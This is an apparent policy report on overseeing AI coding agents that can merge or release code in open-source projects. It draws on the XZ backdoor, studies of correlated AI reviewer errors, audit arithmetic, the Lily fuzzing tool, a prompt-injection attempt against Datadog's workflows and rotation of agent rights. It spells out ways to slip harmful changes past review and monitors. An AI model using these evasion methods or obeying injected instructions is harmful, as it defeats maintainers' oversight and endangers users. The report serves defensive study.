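The maintainers can grant part of the request. The agent could draft the release notes, start the build and queue the package, but it could not approve the release or change the publishing settings or workflow files. One of the two maintainers who don't operate the agent would approve each release, because approval by the agent's operator would not bring in a second party.

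A year of good work is a reason to let the agent prepare releases, but not to drop the approval. Supporters of gradual promotion would say that keeping it wastes good evidence. Approval takes one person some time per release, which is a small burden for a library that publishes once a month but might not be for a company that deploys hundreds of changes a week and can undo each of them.

If the operator is the project's only maintainer, no one else can approve. The hosted build and the second factor still help against a stolen token or an agent that exceeds its task. For an independent check, the maintainer could ask a Linux distribution or a related project to rebuild each release before it goes out.

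The controls work better against the agent than against Jia Tan, mainly because the project knows it is dealing with an agent. The project can refuse to make the agent an owner or approver, and the agent can't physically touch a security key. If a hostile operator presents the agent as a human volunteer and touches the key for it, the answers in Jia Tan's column apply instead.

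## Independent review of a trusted agent's changes

A required approval protects a project only if the approver can recognise a harmful change and is free to reject it. This is hard to arrange for a trusted agent because its operator may control the approving account, or the reviewer may be another AI model that makes the same mistakes. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives a rough idea of how much a second reviewer helps, but most of it covers ordinary errors rather than deliberately deceptive code.

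### What makes a review independent

An independent review comes from a reviewer whom the author does not control and whose errors are not tied to the author's. For an agent's changes, this means three conditions:

- The agent and its operator cannot choose, operate or imitate the reviewer.
- The reviewer looks directly at the code and the test results, and not only at the author's explanation of them.
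- The reviewer and the author do not tend to miss the same faults.

These conditions rule out approval from an operator's second account or from an invented account like the one in the July 2026 incident. They also rule out approval from the developer who asked for the change, even if they read the code carefully, because they set the task and want the result.

It is less clear whether a second copy of the same model counts as an independent reviewer. Another organisation might run it and show it only the code, so that the first copy's operator has no influence over it. But the copies share faults, so the second may well treat a flaw as harmless if the first did, and the same hidden instruction could mislead both.

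Explanations can undermine a review even when the reviewer is a separate person. The Anaconda maintainer had good doubts, but plausible replies gradually persuaded them to give in. AI reviewers may have a similar weakness. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an earlier pilot in which AI reviewers that could see previous reviewers' conclusions only agreed with them. A project can reduce this risk by asking each reviewer to record a verdict before reading the discussion.

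### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful changes. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of those changes. If they always miss the same changes, 20% still get through and the second reviewer adds nothing. More generally, if each misses a share *m* and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

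| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Harmful changes that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.75 | 16% |
| 1 | 20% |

The project's records would show two approvals in every row, so counting approvals doesn't tell a maintainer which row applies.

The studies here do not report this correlation for reviewers of malicious code, but AI models often make the same mistakes on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models,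 whereas human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. If code reviewers' misses were correlated at 0.77, two reviewers would both miss about 16% of harmful changes.

Choosing a model from a different company may help only a little. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors whoever made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

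People also share blind spots. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers wrote security code with and without GitHub Copilot. None produced a fully secure solution either way, and many didn't realise that theirs was insecure. The experiment didn't test code review, but someone who can't see a weakness in their own code may not see it in an agent's.

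### One AI model reviewing another's work

Song tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of work, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them. Each contained five planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different company's model together found 56.7%.

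Reviews by different models also overlapped less. Between 37% and 46% of the errors found by either review appeared in both, compared with 52% when the same model reviewed something twice. This supports mixing models, but two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

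These results are provisional. Song is the sole author, the records of the same-model reviews lack the original output, and one batch was so doubtful that Song excluded it. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, even though nobody had tried to hide them.

Ability mattered even more in an experiment in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). One model wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution, without running it, and submitted either the original or a corrected version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed the hidden tests.

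| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own solutions, it repaired three and broke three. GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's solutions and broke thirteen, so review by a different model did more harm than self-review. But GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions considerably, which shows that a model can find ordinary bugs by reviewing its own work.

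The harm came from reviewers that could rewrite the program. If an AI reviewer can only raise objections, a mistaken objection wastes somebody's time but doesn't break the code. The wasted time can add up, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models tend to criticise correct code and may defend wrong decisions with persuasive explanations. More elaborate instructions can make this worse.

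Neither experiment included sabotage, so an AI reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a patient attacker has not sabotaged a change. Its objections can still help a human reviewer.

### How often people review agents' changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. No one, human or AI, had reviewed 61% of them. AI alone had reviewed more than half of the rest, so people reviewed only about 16% of the total.

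Within the same projects, however, people took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of those written by humans, by a calculation from the study's counts. But about 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on human work. The remaining comments include brief approvals as well as detailed criticism, so even one of these doesn't by itself show that somebody examined the code.

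Newer data suggest that projects have become more careful. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human work. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the changes was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. The paper notes that its conclusion depends on whether this developer counts as an independent reviewer. Under this report's definition the developer does not, so agents' changes still get less independent review than people's.

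Reviewers may also become less thorough with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agent pull requests by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human work in the same projects declined over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. Better agent code could also explain the rise, but Yu and colleagues could not measure code quality. They suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals.

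This doesn't fit easily with what developers report about themselves. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, though they described checking both in largely similar ways. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny or just more mistakes to correct.

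Agarwal and colleagues used practitioners' accounts to develop a theory of how agents affect code review. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100. Practitioners often say that a heavy workload leads reviewers to skim, and that AI-written code looks polished enough to make them less careful. The code can also be hard to judge because nobody can say why the agent wrote it that way. Practitioners also say that reviewers read more closely when they expect the code to be wrong. The theory is a set of proposals for later studies to test, and its sources include companies that sell review tools.

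None of these studies measured how often human reviewers catch malicious changes, which is another reason for a project to test its own reviewers with planted faults.

### What random audits can catch

A project that can't have every change independently reviewed might audit a random sample. Suppose it audits a fifth of an agent's changes and catches half of the harmful ones it audits. The chance of catching any one harmful change is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. If the agent makes five harmful changes, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. That chance reaches 95% when the agent has made 29 harmful changes.

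Random audits are therefore good at finding an agent that repeatedly does something wrong but poor at stopping an attacker who needs to succeed only once. A single harmful change would get through nine times out of ten. Przymus and Durieux counted eight malicious commits in the XZ attack. At these invented rates, and if the chance of catching each commit were independent, the project would have had a 57% chance of catching at least one. But every one of those chances would have depended on whether an auditor could see anything wrong with a damaged test archive.

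The project should also finish its audits before it publishes a release. Jia Tan committed the hidden code one day before publishing the release that contained it. An audit the following week might have exposed the attack sooner than Freund did, but users would already have had the backdoor. The agent must not be able to predict which changes the audits will cover. Otherwise, it could put harmful code in a change that nobody will check.

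### Changes that are harmless on their own

The audit formula works only if each harmful change contains something an auditor could recognise. An attacker can get around this by splitting the attack across several changes. For example, one change adds a test file, another adds a function that unpacks files, and a third makes the build use that function. If no single change gives a careful reviewer a reason to object, the chance of catching each one is zero, even if every change is audited.

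A reviewer can instead examine everything that has changed since the last trusted release, which is the last one that was independently reviewed or that came out before the agent gained its rights. The reviewer then sees the unpacking function next to the file it unpacks. Comparing only with the previous release could miss a part that the attacker had already shipped. The comparison should also include the published archive, since the malicious XZ build script never appeared in the repository.

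The drawback is size. Two releases can differ by thousands or millions of lines, and few people can read that much closely. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, present a tool called Lily that narrows the search by running the program. It uses fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs to see how it reacts. Lily works in four steps:

1. It runs the new version on inputs saved from earlier tests and records which combinations of requests the program normally makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program.
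2. It generates new inputs for ten minutes and looks for combinations that it has not seen.
3. It tries each suspicious input on the old version. If the old version does the same thing, the change isn't to blame.
4. It shows a human the changed lines that caused the new behaviour.

Kokkonis and colleagues reproduced a 2011 attack on the file server vsFTPd, in which a smiley in the username gave an attacker access to the machine. The infected release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines in five files. Lily reduced this difference to seven lines in one file.

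Lily was tested on 13 open-source programs, mostly with backdoors that researchers had created for such experiments. It detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on single commits and 83% of runs on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on harmless commits and 4.3% of runs on harmless releases. Because the inputs vary at random, a repeat run can catch a backdoor that the first run missed. For one program, Lily found the backdoor in 14 of 20 runs on the commit, so two runs would both miss it about 9% of the time if they were independent.

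Repetition won't help when an attacker has made the backdoor unreachable by the tests. In the commits that Kokkonis and colleagues measured, the tests reached only about 32% of the code on average. They note that a backdoor can use a cryptographic check to stay inactive during fuzzing, as the one in XZ Utils did. XZ is not among the three past attacks that they say Lily would probably have prevented.

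Attackers can also make Lily less effective by first merging the condition that will trigger the backdoor, without the harmful code. Test inputs that meet the condition then become part of Lily's baseline for normal behavior, so it is less likely to flag the harmful code when that is added later. A stricter mode discards inputs that produce different behavior in the two versions. This blocked the technique in the experiments but may cause more false alarms. Kokkonis and colleagues also suggest running Lily on the hosting platform, because a project's own maintainers can often skip its automated checks.

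Despite these gaps, adding a tool like this to a language model's review could help more than adding a second language model. The tool checks what the program does when it runs, so polished code and a persuasive explanation don't affect its results.

### Datadog and hackerbot-claw, February 2026

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, has published *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper), an account of its AI reviewer facing a real attack. The reviewer, BewAIre, uses language models to label changes as harmless or malicious, and Datadog's security team follows up its warnings. A GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent, targeted two of Datadog's projects. Between 27 February and 2 March, the account opened 16 pull requests in various organisations' projects.

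The first pull request to Datadog arrived at 05:26:25 UTC, with a command hidden in the name of a documentation file. An automated workflow tried to run the command 17 seconds later and failed. BewAIre flagged the pull request 16 seconds after that. Eighteen minutes after the first attempt, the account sent an improved version. BewAIre flagged it too, but the command worked, and the attacker used it to add a new branch containing a harmless commit.

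The AI reviewer was right both times but didn't prevent the break-in, because the workflow ran strangers' input before anyone could act on a warning. Datadog's general rules limited the damage by stopping the workflow from changing the main branch, altering release tags or approving pull requests. The workflow also had no important secrets to steal. The warnings helped the team find the faulty workflow, which it fixed the same day.

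About two hours after the first attempt, the account tried to manipulate another workflow, in which Claude sorted incoming reports. One report contained instructions to add the attacker to the list of people who must approve changes. The entry would have been invalid, but the attacker was trying to become a reviewer of its own changes. Claude identified the instructions as an attack and ignored them. Hamsen and colleagues still warn against relying on the model to do so, citing an estimate that someone with 100 attempts would have a 21.7% chance of manipulating Claude Opus 4.6. An AI reviewer that reads attackers' code faces the same risk.

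This is a vendor's account of its own system. Datadog says it receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week from inside and outside the company, but it does not report how many malicious ones BewAIre misses or how often it raises false alarms. The attack was also crude, with an encoded command in a filename and an account name that revealed its purpose. A trusted agent's harmful change would probably be much harder to spot.

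### Showing reviewers which changes are risky

A reviewer can also miss a dangerous change because they don't know that the file matters. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a governance manifest, a set of files that divides a project's code into risk zones and specifies, for each zone, what evidence a change needs and who must confirm it. None of the 50 GitHub repositories examined in the paper coordinated all of these elements. Five classified contributions by risk in some way, and two specified what evidence a risky or AI-assisted change required.

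In a test of the idea, 15 people each reviewed five tasks with the help of AI agents. The tasks ranged from a documentation fix to changes in login code and automated workflows. Participants used ordinary materials for some reviews and the manifest's for others. They identified the project's exact risk level in 37 of 38 reviews with the manifest and 15 of 37 without it. Without the manifest, they often made sensible technical comments but treated changes to core code or workflows as routine.

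The manifest materials included a summary of the risk, so the experiment partly measured whether participants and their agents could find and use an answer they had already been given. It didn't test whether they could recognise malicious code, and the tasks were artificial.

In a second experiment, 15 other people had their agents prepare the evidence for 45 changes. All 45 final packages gave the correct risk level and left the review to the maintainers. But these participants were cooperating, and a hostile author could fill in the same forms. The platform should therefore determine the risk zone from the files that changed, and reviewers should run the tests themselves.

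### Whether volunteers can do this work

One objection to requiring independent review is that most projects have no one to do it. XZ Utils had one active maintainer, and even at the well-funded company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew twice as fast as the number of reviewers. Requiring independent review of every change could lead volunteers to approve changes unread, which would delay the project's work without protecting it.

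Supporters of independent review reply that projects can reserve it for code that builds, protects or releases the software. Suppose an agent makes 20 changes a week and two of them touch such code. If the project reviews those two and audits a fifth of the others, it needs about six independent reviews instead of 20. If the reviewer catches half of all harmful changes, an attack has a 50% chance of being caught in the reserved code and a 10% chance elsewhere. Many practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample favour this kind of selection. They expect shorter waits than if every change were reviewed, though nobody has tested this.

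A file's type is a poor guide to whether a change is safe. The XZ backdoor was hidden in test data, and hackerbot-claw was able to attack using just the name of a documentation file. Projects should therefore require independent review of changes to any file that an automated system reads or runs. Attackers will look for files that this rule misses, so somebody still needs to review the accumulated changes before a release.

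That last review is easier to staff because the work depends more on the number of releases than on the number of pull requests. Linux distributions have their own reasons to check new versions, and Kokkonis and colleagues designed Lily's release test for such checks. A test takes ten minutes on a modest server, although someone must first write the program that supplies its inputs. AI review is also cheap. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, having Claude review GPT-5.5's solutions added about 25 cents per task, though real changes are often larger than the contest programs it reviewed.

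Neither can provide someone who has the time and knowledge to judge a warning and the authority to stop the release. If a project has nobody like that apart from the agent's operator, it is safer to let the agent propose changes but not merge or publish them.

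## Expiry of rights and rotation of reviewers, agents and credentials

A project that finds independent reviewers for an agent still has to decide how long the reviewers, the agent and its credentials should stay in place. Rights in open source often have no end date. Committer status at the Apache Software Foundation never expires, although the foundation may deactivate a long-inactive account for security. A project could instead change its reviewers, agents and credentials regularly, or let rights lapse unless somebody renews them. People call several of these practices rotation, but each affects a different part of the XZ pattern.

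| Practice | What it can interrupt | Why Jia Tan might still have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing credentials | A takeover with a stolen password, token or key | A maintainer receives the new credentials |
| Changing who reviews | Weaker checks, and a harmful change that the new reviewer can recognise | XZ had no other active reviewer |
| Changing which agent or model does the work | Weaker checks and the harmful change, if the replacement takes over the whole job | The attacker might control the replacement too |
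| Letting rights lapse | Wider rights | A good record makes renewal easy |

None of the four interrupts the useful work, which the project wants anyway.

Replacing credentials helps least against an attacker like Jia Tan, because it mainly limits how long a thief can use stolen ones. If a project replaces a token every 90 days, someone who steals it on a random day can use it for 45 days on average. That might cut short a slow campaign, but the TanStack attacker needed only minutes. Short-lived publishing credentials leave less to steal, and a project should replace any longer-lived credentials immediately after a suspected theft or a maintainer's departure.

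Rotating signing keys requires more caution, because frequent changes would accustom users to accepting unfamiliar keys. Fedora's package accepted Jia Tan's key during an apparently normal handover. A second maintainer should confirm any new key through a separate channel.

### Compulsory leave in banking

Banks have long made employees in sensitive jobs take time off. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025), first issued in December 1996, explains that most internal frauds require the offender's constant presence to avoid discovery. It calls for an absence of at least two consecutive weeks, long enough for pending transactions to clear. Another employee must do the absent person's daily work. The bank must also cut off the absent person's remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out their instructions. Smaller banks may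 continuously rotate assignments instead.

The XZ attack also depended on Jia Tan's constant presence. Three days after releasing version 5.6.0, Jia Tan emailed a developer to get it into Fedora 40, according to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. When the Valgrind errors appeared on 4 March, Jia Tan supplied the false fix and then the new test files. A two-week absence starting on release day, 24 February, would have lasted until 9 March, so somebody else would have had to explain those errors and might have found their cause.

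An attack could avoid this by starting just after the leave ended, so the person taking leave should not choose the dates. Another account could also continue the work. On 25 March someone using the name Hans Jansen, who had earlier contributed code that the backdoor relied on, asked Debian to adopt version 5.6.1. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* found no trace of Jansen elsewhere on the internet. A project can forbid such indirect access, but it can't enforce the rule without knowing that the two accounts are connected.

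Leave is easier to arrange for an agent. The project suspends the agent's account and tokens, and a maintainer or another operator's agent does its whole job for two weeks, preferably including a release. If the same operator supplies the replacement, the exercise may reveal a fault in the first agent but is unlikely to expose a hostile operator.

### Evidence that rotation exposes fraud

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people who defrauded their employers. Where the victim organisation had job rotation or compulsory leave, the median loss was $65,000 and the fraud lasted a median of 8 months. Without either, the figures were $128,000 and 12 months. The ACFE also lists refusal to take leave as a warning sign, with a median loss of $250,000 in the cases where it appeared.

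These figures don't prove that rotation halves losses. The cases include only detected frauds, and well-run organisations tend to have many controls at once. In the same data, having a code of conduct went with a 50% lower median loss, a slightly larger difference than for rotation, and few people would credit the code alone with that. The ACFE also found rotation in only 8% of victim organisations with fewer than 100 employees, compared with 32% of larger ones.

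Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, found that bank loan officers who expected a colleague to take over a borrower through rotation wrote more accurate reports with more bad news in them. The officers knew that a successor could discover anything they hid.

Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, found the opposite effect at an Indian public-sector bank. The bank moved its officers after about three years, and its crop loans all fell due after exactly 12 months, so officers knew which loans would fall due after they left. Loans from the last six months of an officer's expected tenure were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, and loans from the last month were 22% more likely. Farmers had few financial records, so when a loan failed, the bank couldn't tell whether the first officer had chosen badly or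 the second had monitored badly. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that both officers put in less effort.

Rotation therefore works better when the successor can check what the predecessor did. This is easier with agents because the project can keep their command logs, test results and build records. A successor will find it much harder to verify a maintainer's impression that a contributor is reliable.

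### Five reviewers, one of them lenient

Suppose a project has five reviewers. Four catch every harmful change they can recognise, and one approves everything. The project can assign an agent one reviewer at random and keep that reviewer permanently, or draw a new one for each change. The better choice depends on the attack:

| Attack | Chance of success with one permanent reviewer | Chance with a new draw each time |
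|---|---|---|
| Three recognisably harmful steps, all of which must pass | 20% | 0.8% |
| One recognisably harmful change, with ten attempts allowed | 20% | 89% |
| Three parts that look harmless unless one strict reviewer sees them all | 20% | 97% |

The first attack requires drawing the lenient reviewer three times in a row, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. The second requires drawing that reviewer only once in ten attempts. Each attempt misses the lenient reviewer 80% of the time, so the chance of at least one draw is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A permanent strict reviewer would have rejected all ten attempts.

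Rotation does worst against the third attack because it splits its parts among several people. One strict reviewer sees all three parts only 3.2% of the time. Reviewing everything that has changed since the last trusted release would be a better defence.

Repeated attempts occur in banking too. Berg, Puri and Rocholl, in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied loan officers whose pay rewarded volume. Officers increasingly re-entered an application until it passed the bank's cut-off, and loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. A project can make retrying harder by returning a revised change to the reviewer who rejected it and showing every reviewer the author's earlier rejections. This works less well if the attacker can return under another name.

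Authors must also have no influence over the draw. In a project where whoever is free picks up the next change, an attacker can wait until a lenient reviewer is free. The calculation also depends on the reviewers' errors being independent. Copies of one AI model may make the same errors, so rotating among them may change very little.

Changing reviewers can also disrupt informal deals, such as two developers approving changes from each other's agents without reading them. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested a similar idea in a laboratory game. One player could pay another, who could then make a decision that helped the payer at everyone else's expense. With pairs drawn at random each round, average payments were 44% lower than with fixed pairs, and the harmful decisions fell by two thirds.

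*Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) later found a narrower effect in an experiment where officials had committed to return favours. Rotation left the share of firms offering bribes unchanged but reduced how often officials accepted them. We can't learn much from either experiment about a maintainer who approves a bad change out of exhaustion.

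### What changing reviewers costs

In *Employee and contractor rotation*, New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office warns that people who stay too long in a post learn how to exploit its weaknesses. In code review, the same familiarity helps an honest reviewer find faults that a replacement may miss.

Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, estimated the size of this drawback with simulations based on more than 80,000 reviews from five large projects, including Rust and Kubernetes. For each review, they replaced one actual reviewer with someone chosen by a rule. They measured expertise as the share of the changed files that the reviewers had previously edited or reviewed. They also counted files at risk, which at most one active developer knew.

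| Rule for choosing the replacement | Expertise | Files at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever would learn most | −41% | +72% |
| Whoever would learn, favouring people likely to stay | −24% | −30% |
| An expert with a light workload, or a likely stayer when few people know a file | +3% | −28% |

The first rule spread reviews widely, but often to people who soon left and took their knowledge with them. The third avoided most of this loss by rotating reviewers only where knowledge was scarce. It also made the workload 12% less concentrated, which matters because a fifth of the reviewers did at least three-quarters of the reviews. However, Hajari and colleagues did not measure how many faults the replacements would have caught, and they chose large projects because small ones have few candidate reviewers.

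Rotation is most useful when several people know the code and an attack has to pass review more than once. It can do harm when the replacement doesn't know the code, when an attacker can keep retrying, or when a reviewer must see the whole attack to recognize it. A project with enough people can combine continuity and rotation by giving sensitive code one permanent reviewer and drawing a second at random for each change. With five reviewers, one of them lenient, this always blocks the first two attacks in the example because at least one strict reviewer sees every change. The third still succeeds about 19% of the time. The drawback is that every change needs two reviews.

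### Rights that lapse

Security standards commonly call for periodic access reviews, in which someone checks who holds which rights and removes any that are no longer needed. Open-source foundations have a simpler version for people who stop contributing. The Eclipse Foundation (2026) considers abandoned committer accounts the most at risk of takeover. It also notes that a long list of inactive committers makes a project look healthier than it is.

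At the OpenWallet Foundation, which hosts software for digital wallets, a maintainer who is inactive for six months faces a public proposal to remove their rights. The maintainer receives a notice, and the proposal stays open for at least a week. Under project rules on the Apache Software Foundation's wiki, a committee member revokes an inactive committer's access. The committer can get it back by emailing a request within a year.

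After an account takeover, a request by email may not be enough. In the Fedora case, Williamson could not tell whether the account's owner or an attacker was writing to him. A project should confirm such a request another way, such as a video call with someone who knows the person.

Rules that revoke rights after inactivity would not have caught Jia Tan, who was always active, and an agent stays active for as long as its operator runs it. To cover both cases, rights would have to expire on a fixed date. If Jia Tan's commit rights had lasted one year from December 2022, they would have come up for renewal about two months before the backdoor. Lasse Collin would probably have renewed them, because the work was good.

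At renewal, Collin would instead have needed to ask which checks Jia Tan had taken over since the last approval. By then Jia Tan was receiving the OSS-Fuzz reports and publishing every release, which would have given Collin a reason to build the next release himself. Building it from the public code would have kept out malicious code added only to the release archive, but not code committed to the repository.

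### Whether a new model should inherit its predecessor's rights

The case for letting an upgraded agent inherit its predecessor's rights is that upgrades are frequent and often make an agent safer. GPT-6 Astra, for example, resisted prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol. If agents lost their rights with every upgrade, operators might delay upgrades or hide them.

But a new model can also be more dangerous in the situations that matter for a release. When Anthropic replayed the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 began the attack far more often than three other models did. An account that switched from one of those models to Mythos 5 would have kept its clean history.

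It therefore makes sense to attach rights to the job and require each model to qualify for them. If the operator stays the same, its history of honest disclosure still counts, but the old model's clean changes may not predict whether the new model's changes will be clean. The new version can propose changes immediately because people review them. It should not merge changes or prepare releases until it has passed the tests for those tasks. Until then, the old version can keep its rights if the provider still offers it.

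Some projects might want to change models regularly in case one has a hidden fault. This shortens the time spent with any one faulty model but increases the chance of using one at some point. If each model had an independent 1% chance of being faulty, a project that used ten in turn would have almost a 10% chance of using at least one faulty one. Changing models regularly could therefore help an attacker who needs only one harmful release.

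### A workable renewal rule

A small project could adopt a rule like this for any agent that can merge changes or prepare releases:

| What triggers renewal | What the project checks |
|---|---|
| A year since the last approval | Which rights the agent used, which checks it or its operator now controls, and a sample of its changes |
| A new model, or a major change to its instructions, tools or memory | Routine tasks, attempts to mislead it, and tasks it can complete only by breaking a rule |
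| A new operator, or a suspected takeover | The operator's identity, all credentials, and everything the account has done since the last trusted release |
| Six months without activity | Whether the agent still needs the rights |

To test a new model, the project can run it and the old one on the same private tasks. A minor change of settings can get a shorter test, but the maintainers should decide what counts as minor. Repeating a few tests every month is also worthwhile, in case the provider has changed the model without notice.

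Two maintainers who don't operate the agent should decide whether to renew its rights, and at least one of them should be someone who didn't approve them last time. If they disagree or nobody replies, the rights lapse. If a project's only maintainer operates the agent, someone from a related project could give the second opinion, but until someone does, the agent should only propose changes. Maintainers can grant an exception in writing with an end date. The Federal Reserve likewise expects banks to document exceptions to compulsory leave and tell their internal auditors.

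When rights lapse, the project cancels the agent's credentials and scheduled jobs. The agent's open pull requests stay open, but a person has to review and merge them. The project discards any queued release, and a maintainer rebuilds it from reviewed code. Each unfinished task needs a named new owner, because evidence from the Indian loans suggests that work can suffer when it passes between two people and neither can be held responsible. If the task is an urgent security fix, a maintainer takes it over immediately and a second person approves the release.
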